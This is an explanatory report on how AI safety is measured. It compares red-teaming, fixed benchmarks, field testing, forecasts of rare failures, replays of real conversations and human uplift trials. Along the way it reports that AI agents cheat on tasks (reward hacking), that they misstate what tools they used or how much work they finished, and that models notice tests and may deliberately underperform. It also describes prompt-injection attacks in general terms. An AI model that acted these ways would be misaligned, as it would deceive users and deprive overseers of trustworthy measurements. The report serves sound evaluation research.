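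A harness that preserves a model's reasoning lets the model use what it has already worked out, whereas a hint that reveals the next step does part of the task for it. Success with hints therefore shows that a model can follow a plan, but not that it can devise one. gpt-oss made progress on the simulated networks only with hints and could not complete them alone, though it might still be useful to a person who already had a plan.

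Whether the distinction between taught and revealed skills matters depends on what an adversary can do. For an open-weight model, a taught skill matters as much as a revealed one if the adversary is able to do the training. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have, so their result is closer to an upper limit for novices. For a closed model that outsiders can't retrain, teaching it a new skill is weak evidence about how its customers could misuse it. In either case, if the same training would work equally well on a model that is already public, a new release adds little danger.

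### When to stop

Testers can always make one more attempt or try one more tool, so a sceptic can reasonably object that a failed search doesn't show that a model could never do something. But a safety decision usually needs only a narrower claim, that the people described in the threat model couldn't get the model to do it. Testers can stop when they have searched about as hard as those people could.

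Testers have to match an attacker's number of attempts as well as the method. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts and the model succeeds 3 per cent of the time. The attacker has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, but testers who make only ten attempts have about a 74 per cent chance of seeing every one fail. Testers need about 100 attempts to have the same chance of finding the capability. AISI reports that a cyber run of up to 50 million tokens costs about $10 on average, so 100 attempts at one such task would cost about $1,000. Testing many tasks this thoroughly costs far more, and an attacker needs to succeed at only one of them.

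Attackers differ in how many attempts they can make. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to gpt-oss's results and estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional-level challenges. They think this may be feasible for a well-funded group searching public code for weaknesses on its own computers. Someone trying to go unnoticed on another person's network would probably be caught before making that many. A fair test for this attacker would allow fewer attempts and count the alarms, which AISI's simulations did not do.

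AISI is working on what it calls minimum informative budgets, which would let testers stop once a larger budget no longer brings harder tasks within a model's reach. This would keep testers from stopping while the curve is still rising, but it wouldn't reveal a bad harness, as Astra's apparent ceiling in the sixties shows. Testers therefore need to vary the harness before they treat a flat curve as the model's limit.

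Irregular proposes tracking the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. The figure is high when the budget per attempt is very small, because hardly any attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens go mostly to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests choosing a budget near the lowest point. This is a sensible way to estimate what an attack would cost, but the figure is undefined until an attempt succeeds, so testers can't use it to decide when to give up on a search that has found nothing. Partial progress is more useful for that decision, since a model that usually gets through 30 of 32 steps warrants a longer search than one that stalls at the fifth.

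Any stopping point also goes out of date. AISI points out that as tokens get cheaper, more people can afford larger budgets, and better harnesses also become more widely available. The developer of a closed model can repeat the search and restrict access if the result changes. But OpenAI could not recall gpt-oss once people had downloaded it, so its search had to estimate what people could do with methods not yet invented.

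## Comparisons of red-teaming and benchmarks on the same systems

Researchers have to apply red-teaming and benchmarking to the same system to learn how the two methods' results relate. Repeating a red-teaming search with more effort shows only what the weaker search missed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applies both methods to the same systems in its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which also studies ordinary use.

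### The ARIA pilot

NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) uses three kinds of test for different purposes. Model testing confirms the abilities a developer claims, red-teaming stress-tests the application, and field testing examines how people normally use it. Model testing uses prompts written in advance, so it is a small benchmark.

Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, as Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (2025). The applications had up to three harmless tasks: discussing television series without spoilers, planning meals around a person's diet, and planning trips. Each task stood in for something more serious. For example, NIST (2025) used plot twists to represent private or dangerous information.

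*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports on 51 red-teamers, 19 field testers and 196 annotated sessions. Its benchmark had only 16 prompts: three about the series *Friends*, eight about a Fourth of July barbecue and five about a trip to Baltimore. Red-teamers had instructions to break each application's guardrails, which cover what it must withhold and what it must provide. Field testers chatted about the task until they felt they had the information they needed. Annotators then answered standard questions about the conversations, and both groups of testers filled in questionnaires.

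The table gives the scores NIST published for three of the applications, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher means more risk.

| Application and measure | Fixed prompts | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner, overall | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide, overall | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner, overall | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |
| Travel planner, guardrail violations only | 3.00 | 3.87 | 3.42 |
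| Television guide, guardrail violations only | 5.00 | 5.40 | 3.26 |
| Meal planner, guardrail violations only | 5.33 | 4.24 | 2.50 |

The travel planner got its highest overall score from red-teaming, the television guide from field testing and the meal planner from fixed prompts. But the overall scores also cover faults such as stale information and stilted dialogue, and the questions behind them differ between methods. The guardrail question is closer to what the red-teamers were searching for, and annotators answered it for all three methods. On that question, red-teaming scored higher than field testing for every application, as one would expect if people break the rules more often when they try to. The gap was small for the travel planner, perhaps because it made mistakes even when users did little to provoke them.

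The fixed prompts predicted the field testing results poorly, overstating the meal planner's guardrail violations and slightly understating the travel planner's. Greenberg and colleagues suggest three explanations for the meal planner's high violation score on the fixed prompts. The field testers may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the application may handle isolated automated prompts badly, or the prompts may not reflect how people plan meals. Several of the eight prompts read like replies in a conversation, so an application that received them on their own would have had trouble answering well. One begins "Ok, thanks", and another asks whether the ingredients shouldn't include cheese.

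The television guide's result depends partly on which average is used. NIST took the median of the field testers' questionnaire scores and the mean of the red-teamers'. The field testers' five scores were 5, 5, 5, 1.67 and 0, which have a median of 5 and a mean of 3.33. If NIST had used the mean for both, the guide's field-testing score would have fallen from 4.29 to about 3.46, just below its red-teaming score of 3.55. The high scores came from testers who found the guide unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying. The zero was for the question about whether the guide had revealed spoilers, although annotators recorded guardrail violations in the same level of testing. A person who hasn't seen a series may not recognise a spoiler, and the annotators also counted cases where the guide withheld information it should have given.

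Trained annotators could not tell whether the application had broken a guardrail in 111 of the 741 judgments on that question, or 15 per cent. The samples were small, and Greenberg and colleagues do not rank models by these scores because the method does not yet account for uncertainty. NIST took the highest of the three scores as each application's final result, so the meal planner's 6.30 comes from the eight barbecue prompts. Taking the maximum makes sense when looking for evidence that a problem exists, but it gives little information about how often users encounter the problem.

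The pilot's design is more useful than its numbers. *Reality Check*, whose lead author also led the work on ARIA's evaluation plan, proposes the same combination of red-teaming to identify failures and field testing to measure how common they are in regular use. NIST wants field testing to cover many human interactions, which should show how often and for whom an application does harm or good. Nineteen field testers are too few to show this for any but the most common failures. By the rule of three, a failure that none of them encountered could still affect about 15 per cent of users.

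### How a search becomes a benchmark

Testers can also turn red-teaming results into a benchmark. They collect the inputs that worked, save them as a fixed test set, choose a way to judge the responses and run the same set on every model. Because the test is repeatable, a developer can run it before and after changing a safeguard, and outsiders can compare models without hiring a new red team for each.

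A fixed benchmark built from red-team attacks is more limited than red-teaming, because its attacks can't adapt to the model and it contains only what somebody has already found. Kaur warns that a model may learn to refuse particular wordings without becoming any safer, and recommends reporting how much more often new kinds of attack succeed than known ones. When a model's score on an old benchmark improves, either its safeguards have become stronger or its developer has learned what is in the benchmark.

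The way testers select attacks can also bias the comparison. Suppose two models are equally vulnerable, and each fails on a different random 5 per cent of possible attacks. Testers try 1,000 attacks on the first model, keep the 50 that work and run those on the second. The first model fails on all 50, while the second fails on two or three. The second looks about 20 times as safe only because nobody searched it for weaknesses. To avoid this, testers can gather attacks from models that are not in the comparison, or search every model equally hard.

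HarmBench, released in 2024, standardises only part of the search. It provides a fixed list of harmful requests, 400 by Kaur's count, and a classifier that judges the responses. Researchers can send the requests as they are or run an attack program that adapts each one to the model. The attack program still has to search, but the requests and classifier stay the same, so researchers can compare different programs on the same problems. If they save one program's attacks and reuse them on other models, the attacks are fixed too and no longer adapt to the model being tested.

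### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

The AI security company Gray Swan lists HarmBench among its team's work in *Frontier Research That Has Defined the AI Security Field*. In December 2026 it launched a larger project of this kind, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Many of the tracker's attacks come from public contests in which people try to break anonymous models for prizes. The company has held 19 contests since September 2024, which have produced 8.5 million conversations. It keeps the benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data.

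The benchmarks do not all measure the same kind of thing. For chemical and biological misuse, the main figure is the chance that a model's safeguards fail within one attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4 per cent on the chemical benchmark and 2.9 on the biological one, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7 and 6.2. The reward-hacking benchmark has no attacker and measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, so it is closer to a test of propensity. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, and according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent.

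In prompt injection, attackers hide instructions in material that an AI system processes. iAfrica reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attacks 2.3 per cent of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 per cent of the time, a ratio of 41. The size of this gap depends on how many attacks are allowed. If every attack on a model had the same independent chance of success, those figures would imply about 0.16 per cent per attack for Argon and 17 per cent for Nemotron, a ratio of more than 100. Within 500 attacks, Nemotron would fail almost certainly and Argon about 54 per cent of the time. Real attacks vary in quality, so these estimates are only illustrations, but the figure for many attacks matters to a buyer who expects persistent attackers.

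The contests also show how much a live search depends on who is searching. In November 2026, contestants made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models and succeeded 157,308 times, but only 1,179 of the 4,508 contestants, about 26 per cent, broke any model. A developer who hired one of them at random would have had roughly a three in four chance of receiving a report of no breaks. Some contestants probably gave up early, so a hired tester might do better. Such a report would have been misleading for any of the ranked models, since even the most resistant was broken in 0.3 per cent of attempts. Freezing the attacks lets Gray Swan reuse the successful contestants' discoveries on every later model.

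Fixed benchmark sets need replacing as attackers improve. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, told reporters that attacks are becoming more sophisticated. New contests can supply fresh items, but scores on the old and new sets then don't measure the same thing. Gray Swan has already released a second version of its prompt-injection benchmark. To tell whether a developer's latest model is more resistant than its predecessor, readers need results for both on the same version.

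Gray Swan also sells safety testing. Its *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers a continuous supply of attack results to use in designing guardrails and training, and findings to cite when they release a model. Gray Swan's *Latest News* names Anthropic and OpenAI as users of the company's platform, and their models took the top seven places on the reward-hacking benchmark. Their ranking isn't evidence of favouritism. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls its findings. Nvidia, which developed 12 new benchmarks with Gray Swan, made the model with the worst prompt-injection result.

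Benchmark scores could overstate a model's robustness even without any bias on Gray Swan's part. If a customer trains a model on attacks from the contests that supply the benchmarks, the model may do better on the benchmarks than against unfamiliar attacks. Keeping the benchmark items private prevents training on those exact items but not on similar attacks. Outsiders can't inspect private items for this overlap, so they have to trust Gray Swan to check.

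### Why attack success rates seldom support a ranking

In a month-long contest in spring 2025, people broke 22 models 62,000 times in 1.8 million attempts, a success rate of about 3.4 per cent (Gray Swan, 2025). The rate in a November 2026 contest was 2.8 per cent. These rates don't show whether models became harder to break, because the two contests had different models, contestants and goals. If attackers had become more skilled, the small drop could have hidden a much larger improvement in the models. A contest that attracted many beginners would also have a lower rate.

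Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparisons in published research often have similar faults. They set two conditions for a fair comparison. First, the rates have to estimate quantities that are worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would fail this condition. Second, each rate has to be a valid measurement of the quantity it estimates. If either condition fails, larger samples narrow the confidence intervals but do not make the comparison fair.

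Differences in the number of attempts often make attack success rates hard to compare, because most rates count the goals an attacker achieved regardless of how many attempts each took. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, researchers reported that their attack method achieved 89 per cent of its goals against Meta's Llama 2 13B, while a rival method achieved 31 per cent. For each goal, the first method collected 392 responses and software picked the most promising. The second refined its attack over 500 steps but collected only one response at the end. If a model gives a harmful answer 1 per cent of the time, there is a 98 per cent chance that 392 responses will include at least one.

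Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2. With a single response per goal, the success rate stayed at about 20 per cent under almost all the settings that the first method used. Most of the method's apparent advantage therefore came from counting the best of many responses. They also sent 160 unaltered requests from another study to the smaller Llama model, 50 times each. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In that other study, the best of 17 attack methods scored 88 per cent on the same model, and most of the others scored below 60. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different judges, but researchers who propose an elaborate attack should first show that it works better than repeatedly sending the unaltered request.

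Developers' reports can be ambiguous in the same way. Kaur discusses Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and counted four prompts (1.2 per cent) with at least one response more harmful than a standard refusal. The rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24 per cent, if each of the four prompts produced one such response, to 1.2 per cent, if each produced five. This fivefold range matters for predicting how often users will see such responses.

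The list of goals can mislead too. The study with the 160 requests reported success rates above 80 per cent for one attack on requests about political activities, which OpenAI's policy restricted. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and found that answering would clearly violate the policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. One of the requests about adult content was for tips on using dating apps. A model that answers such requests isn't necessarily unsafe, yet it would score better if it refused them and so became less useful.

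Errors by the judge add a further bias. Suppose a judge flags a share t of the responses that are really harmful and a share f of those that are not. If a model's true success rate is α, the measured rate will on average be

tα + f(1 − α).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of each of two models' responses are harmful, but the judge's labels give rates of 46 per cent for one model and 60 per cent for the other. This happens if the judge catches 76 per cent of the first model's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16 per cent of its harmless ones, while for the second model it catches 90 per cent and wrongly flags 30 per cent. The judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it is about 80 per cent for both models.

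Judges do seem to treat models differently. Another study found that two judges often mistook a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models. HarmBench reports that measured success rates fall as models write longer responses, which Chouldechova and colleagues think may be due to errors that depend on length.

An invented example shows how the number of attempts, the choice of goals and the choice of judge can each reverse a ranking. Half the goals on a list concern fraud and half concern weapons. Model A helps with 60 per cent of the fraud goals on every attempt and never helps with any other goal. Model B has a 10 per cent chance of helping on each attempt, whatever the goal.

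| Set-up | Model A's rate | Model B's rate | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole list, one attempt per goal, perfect judge | 30% | 10% | B |
| Whole list, ten attempts per goal, perfect judge | 30% | 65% | A |
| Weapons goals only, one attempt, perfect judge | 0% | 10% | A |
| Whole list, one attempt, the judge with unequal errors described above | 34% | 36% | A |

The ranking from the imperfect judge is wrong, because the true rates are still 30 and 10 per cent. The other three rankings are correct but measure different things. A bank worried about customers who ask once for help with fraud should prefer model B, and a government worried about weapons should prefer model A, so a single table that ranks the models by "attack success rate" can't serve both.

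Even with a perfect judge and identical goals, a sample can be too small to show a difference between models. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,679 independent prompts per model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between harm rates of 0.5 and 1 per cent. AdvBench's 520 prompts give a 22.6 per cent chance, and HarmBench's 400 give an 18.7 per cent chance. On Gray Swan's chemical benchmark, the rates for two OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, were 1.4 and 2.3 per cent. By the same calculation, detecting a difference of that size would take about 2,800 independent attacks on each model. Attacks that share a template are not independent, so in practice the number would be higher.

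Chouldechova and colleagues criticize only red-teaming that produces rates for comparison. They accept that an exercise can be valuable as an "existence proof" without any measurement.

### Whether benchmark prompts resemble real use

A benchmark can predict how a system will behave in use only if its inputs resemble the ones the system will receive. Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One measure of similarity used the words that two texts share, and the other used numerical representations of their meaning. Benchmark prompts had an average similarity to each other of 0.18 on the first measure and 0.19 on the second, but their similarity to the user queries was only about 0.06 on both.

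Low similarity is partly to be expected, since users ask about cooking, homework and software, and two of their queries chosen at random may also have little in common. Similar wording is also an imperfect guide to risk, because a model can fail in the same way on two requests that share no words. Kaur makes a stronger case against using the two benchmarks to check each other, because on two further measures AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the users' queries. Good results on both therefore don't show that a model will behave well with the public.

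The comparison covers only ordinary use. Kaur points out that a benchmark of attacks could differ greatly from everyday queries and still resemble real attacks, as its designers intend. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so it is unknown whether AdvBench and HarmBench resemble them. The result is evidence against treating a score on these benchmarks as the rate of harm among ordinary users, but not against using the benchmarks to test safeguards.

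The difference can be large. Suppose a service receives ten million queries a day, of which 1,000 resemble AdvBench's requests, and the model responds harmfully to 1 per cent of those, or ten a day. If the model also responds harmfully to one in 100,000 of the remaining queries, ordinary users will receive about 100 harmful responses a day, none of which AdvBench tests for. A sample of real traffic would include ordinary queries like these, though perhaps very few attacks.

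*Reality Check* observes that most benchmarks for generative AI score separate question-and-answer pairs. This makes them badly suited to measuring harms that depend on how people respond, such as relying too much on a system's advice. Using a longer scripted conversation helps only partly, because the script can't react as a person would. Members of a red team read each answer before deciding what to say next, so in this respect red-teaming may be more realistic than a benchmark, even though they are trying to cause failures.

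Most studies of attacks on safeguards treat refusal as safety, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score on AdvBench. Some tests also check for needless refusals, such as XSTest, which includes 250 harmless prompts that a model should answer. The ARIA pilot counted both faults in one guardrail question, so an application can't score well by withholding everything. But a developer can't tell from a single score which fault to fix, and one can be more serious than the other. A meal planner that suggests a dish containing an allergen is more dangerous than one that won't suggest a dessert.

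Kaur thinks collecting real attacks should take priority over enlarging existing benchmarks. Gray Swan's contests are one of the larger sources of human attacks, but contestants pursue goals the organisers set, compete for prizes and have no reason to fear being caught. Their attacks are good evidence of what determined people can make a model do, but weaker evidence of which attacks a deployed system will face, or how often.

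## Evidence from use: how often a capability becomes behaviour or harm

A red team may show that a chatbot can write a convincing scam message, but not how many people will lose money because of it. To estimate that number, an analyst also needs to know how often people ask for such messages, how often the chatbot then writes one, and how much the message improves a scammer's chances. The table gives an example for a service that handles ten million conversations a month. All the numbers are invented.

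| Question | Invented answer | Result per month |
|---|---|---|
| How often do relevant inputs arrive? | 1 conversation in 10,000 asks for a scam message | 1,000 requests |
| How often does the system then show the behaviour? | In response to 5 per cent of requests | 50 messages |
| How much does this change what people can do? | 20 per cent of the senders cheat someone, and 16 per cent would have done so without help | 2 extra victims |

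The red team's discovery shows only that the second figure is above zero. If users asked for a scam message in one conversation in 100, there would be 200 extra victims. If scammers did equally well with a template from the web, there would be no extra victims, though the chatbot would still write 50 messages.

The 5 per cent is a rate per request, and scammers can ask again. If 1,000 people each try up to ten wordings, and each attempt independently has a 5 per cent chance of success, about 400 of them get a message. The number of extra victims then rises from 2 to 16.

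Yu and colleagues do a similar calculation but add estimates of how costly the harm is, which gives a result in dollars. They estimate a medium-sized platform's annual liability at roughly $10,000 under typical assumptions about severity. They also warn that halving a system's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm it does.

### Forecasting behaviour that is too rare to test for

It is hard to measure how often a behaviour occurs when it is rare. If a test produces no failures, the rule of three gives only an upper limit on its frequency. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learn more from the same test by measuring how close each query came to producing the behaviour.

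The first step is to estimate each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour. One way is to send the query many times and count the responses that show the behaviour. Another, which takes less compute, is to measure the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful answer. Even if two queries have never produced the behaviour in testing, one may produce it once in a million attempts and the other once in 10,000.

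Next, they convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima, suggests that the highest scores from many distributions follow a simple pattern:

ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to only the ten highest scores in the test. To project to a deployment of n queries, they extend the line to where the share is 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. They then convert ψ back into a probability, which is their forecast for the riskiest query the deployment is likely to contain.

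Suppose, as an invented example, that the top 1 query in 100 succeeds once in 10^6 attempts, and the top 1 in 1,000 succeeds once in 10^4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and extending the line assumes that it will shrink by a third again with every further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The top query in 10,000 should therefore succeed about once in 460 attempts, and the top query in 100,000 about once in 60. A test of 1,000 queries would probably have produced no harmful response.

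To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries seeking instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For several Claude models, they used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest probability in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. Across all settings, 72 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When they projected from 900 queries to 90,000, the figure was 86 per cent.

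Some of the other forecasts were far off, and the average error across settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent, the remaining 28 per cent must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Underestimating the risk is usually the worse mistake in a safety decision. The method did so 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

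Most of these checks used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, though a model can word the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated harmful information. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

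The combined risk across all queries matters as well as the risk from the riskiest one. If a service receives 500,000 queries and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance of at least one case is above 99 per cent. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude when they started from 1,000 queries.

All these checks drew the test queries and the "deployment" queries from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when real users send something different, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model. In the invented example, the forecast was that the worst of 100,000 queries would succeed once in 60 attempts. If somebody publishes a role-play that works half the time and 1,000 people each try it once, the service will produce about 500 harmful responses. This could not have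 been predicted from the earlier scores, because no test query used the role-play. The forecast can also be too high, since most people never try to extract dangerous instructions.

The projections also covered at most three orders of magnitude, while large services handle billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues think the line would extend that far, but generating enough queries to check would be too expensive.

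The researchers present their forecasting method as an alternative to optimising prompts until the behaviour appears. Optimisation can find cases too rare to come up in use, and it can miss common ones by searching in the wrong place. But the forecasts can also help a red team. In one experiment, the team could spend a fixed budget on many attacks written by a cheap model or fewer written by a better one. The forecasts identified the better choice 63 per cent of the time, and 79 per cent when the results differed by more than a factor of 100.

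### Replaying real conversations

One remedy for unrepresentative queries is to take them from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers randomly sample recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model, remove identifying information, and cut each conversation off after a user's message. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated grader measures the share of replies that show each kind of misbehaviour, and the researchers use that share as their forecast of the rate after release. Once the model is released, they apply the same grader to real traffic and compare the result with the forecast.

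OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) forecast how often models in the GPT-5 series would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and lying to the user about tools. It used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI fixed the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, but made those for earlier models retrospectively. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

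The main comparison was with "challenging prompts", a fixed set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. This is a benchmark built from past failures, similar to those companies build from red-team attacks. When the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change correctly 92 per cent of the time and the challenging prompts 54 per cent, which is close to chance. Those percentages are consistent with 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13, so the comparison may rest on few cases. Still, it suggests that a set of difficult prompts can be a poor guide to whether users will see a problem more or less often.

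For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues also tried assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. This much simpler forecast did better than the challenging prompts. Replaying conversations was more accurate than the simple forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but no better overall. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially. Developers most need to know about those categories, but they can't tell in advance which ones they will be.

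The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They found that most of their large errors came from differences between the software used in the simulation and in the live product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A harness can therefore distort an estimate of frequency as badly as it distorts a search for capabilities.

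The same grader measured both the forecasts and the outcomes, so their agreement doesn't show that either is correct. If the grader missed half of all lies, both rates would be half what they should be, and the forecast would still look accurate. The results also leave out business customers, outside developers who use the models through OpenAI's API, and conversations with attached files.

### When the conversations differ from current use

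Most outside researchers have no access to private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested a public substitute called WildChat, which contains conversations that volunteers had with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. They had five newer models reply to about 100,000 of these conversations and used the rates of misbehaviour in the replies to predict the rates in ChatGPT. The error was less than a factor of about 11 for 95 per cent of the predictions.

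This provides some evidence on the question that Jones and colleagues left open. In ordinary chat, conversations two or three years out of date still gave a rough idea of which failures were common. The errors in these estimates were about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour by agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks. One of the six was misrepresenting how much of the work the agent had finished. WildChat contains few conversations with agents.

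Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from several companies. Eleven of these models also appeared in a ranking from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long scenarios to draw out serious misbehaviour, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. Models that behave well in everyday chat may also behave well under pressure. But Sheahan and Carroll think Petri's overall scores may largely reflect common faults, such as made-up facts, rather than the rare dangerous behaviour it is meant to find. They don't know which explanation is right.

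Agents are harder to replay, even with private data, because each step depends on files and websites that may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses, and gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code and examples of past responses. When another model was shown a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real, it chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

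Even perfect replays would miss rare failures. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI therefore presents the method as a complement to red-teaming.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes two ways to measure it. Researchers can ask a model whether a conversation is a test, or watch for the model to raise the possibility unprompted.

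*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest.

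Traditional tests can be much easier for a model to recognise than simulated conversations. In Williams and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9 per cent of transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It classified only 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones as tests.

Test recognition is a particular threat to claims about how often a model misbehaves. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 in 1,000 real conversations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99 per cent of test prompts. In a benchmark of 100,000 prompts, it would take about 1,000 for real and misbehave on about one of them. That single failure would prove that the model can misbehave, but the measured rate would be 1 in 100,000, a hundred times too low. Adding more prompts of the same kind would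 make this figure look more precise without correcting it.

The bias can also make a model look worse. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it recognises that a simulation has no real consequences. A model that recognises it is being tested may also sandbag, or deliberately underperform, which makes claims that a capability is absent less reliable.

Training can make comparisons of a model's test results over time misleading. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says that some alignment training applied to OpenAI's o3 at least doubled its evaluation awareness. If a model misbehaves less in tests after such training, it may have become better behaved or better at noticing tests.

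Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which altering the internal activity linked to test awareness changed how safely models behaved, though the size and direction of the effect varied between models. It also cites work on open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing statements such as "this may be a test" had at most a small effect on their answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A developer therefore can't work out from a high detection score how far to correct a measured rate, or even in which direction.

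*Igor Ivanov's Shortform* describes Apollo Research's external test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo said it could not properly assess the model's alignment, and gave the model's strong awareness of being tested as a reason.

Replaying real conversations should reduce the problem, but OpenAI tested this under favourable conditions, with GPT-5.2 continuing conversations from its own traffic. Before a release, the new model has to continue conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies. Li and colleagues found that how test-like a transcript seems depends partly on which model wrote it, and that rewriting the last few messages did not remove the effect. The effect appeared mainly between models from different companies, so it may be small when one OpenAI model replaces another. It matters more for outsiders who test one company's model on conversations with another's.

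### Whether access to a model changes what people can do

Even an accurate count of harmful responses doesn't answer the third question in the scam example. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* criticises red-team exercises for ending once harmful content appears, and proposes measuring "harmful capability uplift" instead. In its simplest form, this is the performance of people who have the model divided by the performance of people who have only conventional tools, so a ratio of 1 means the model adds nothing.

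Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a trial of this kind in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The assessors did not know who had used a language model.

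Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). The ratio of these success rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have greatly reduced the chance of success, left it unchanged or more than doubled it.

So few people finished that the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without language models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the rate they saw, they calculate that the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent.

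Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with language models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

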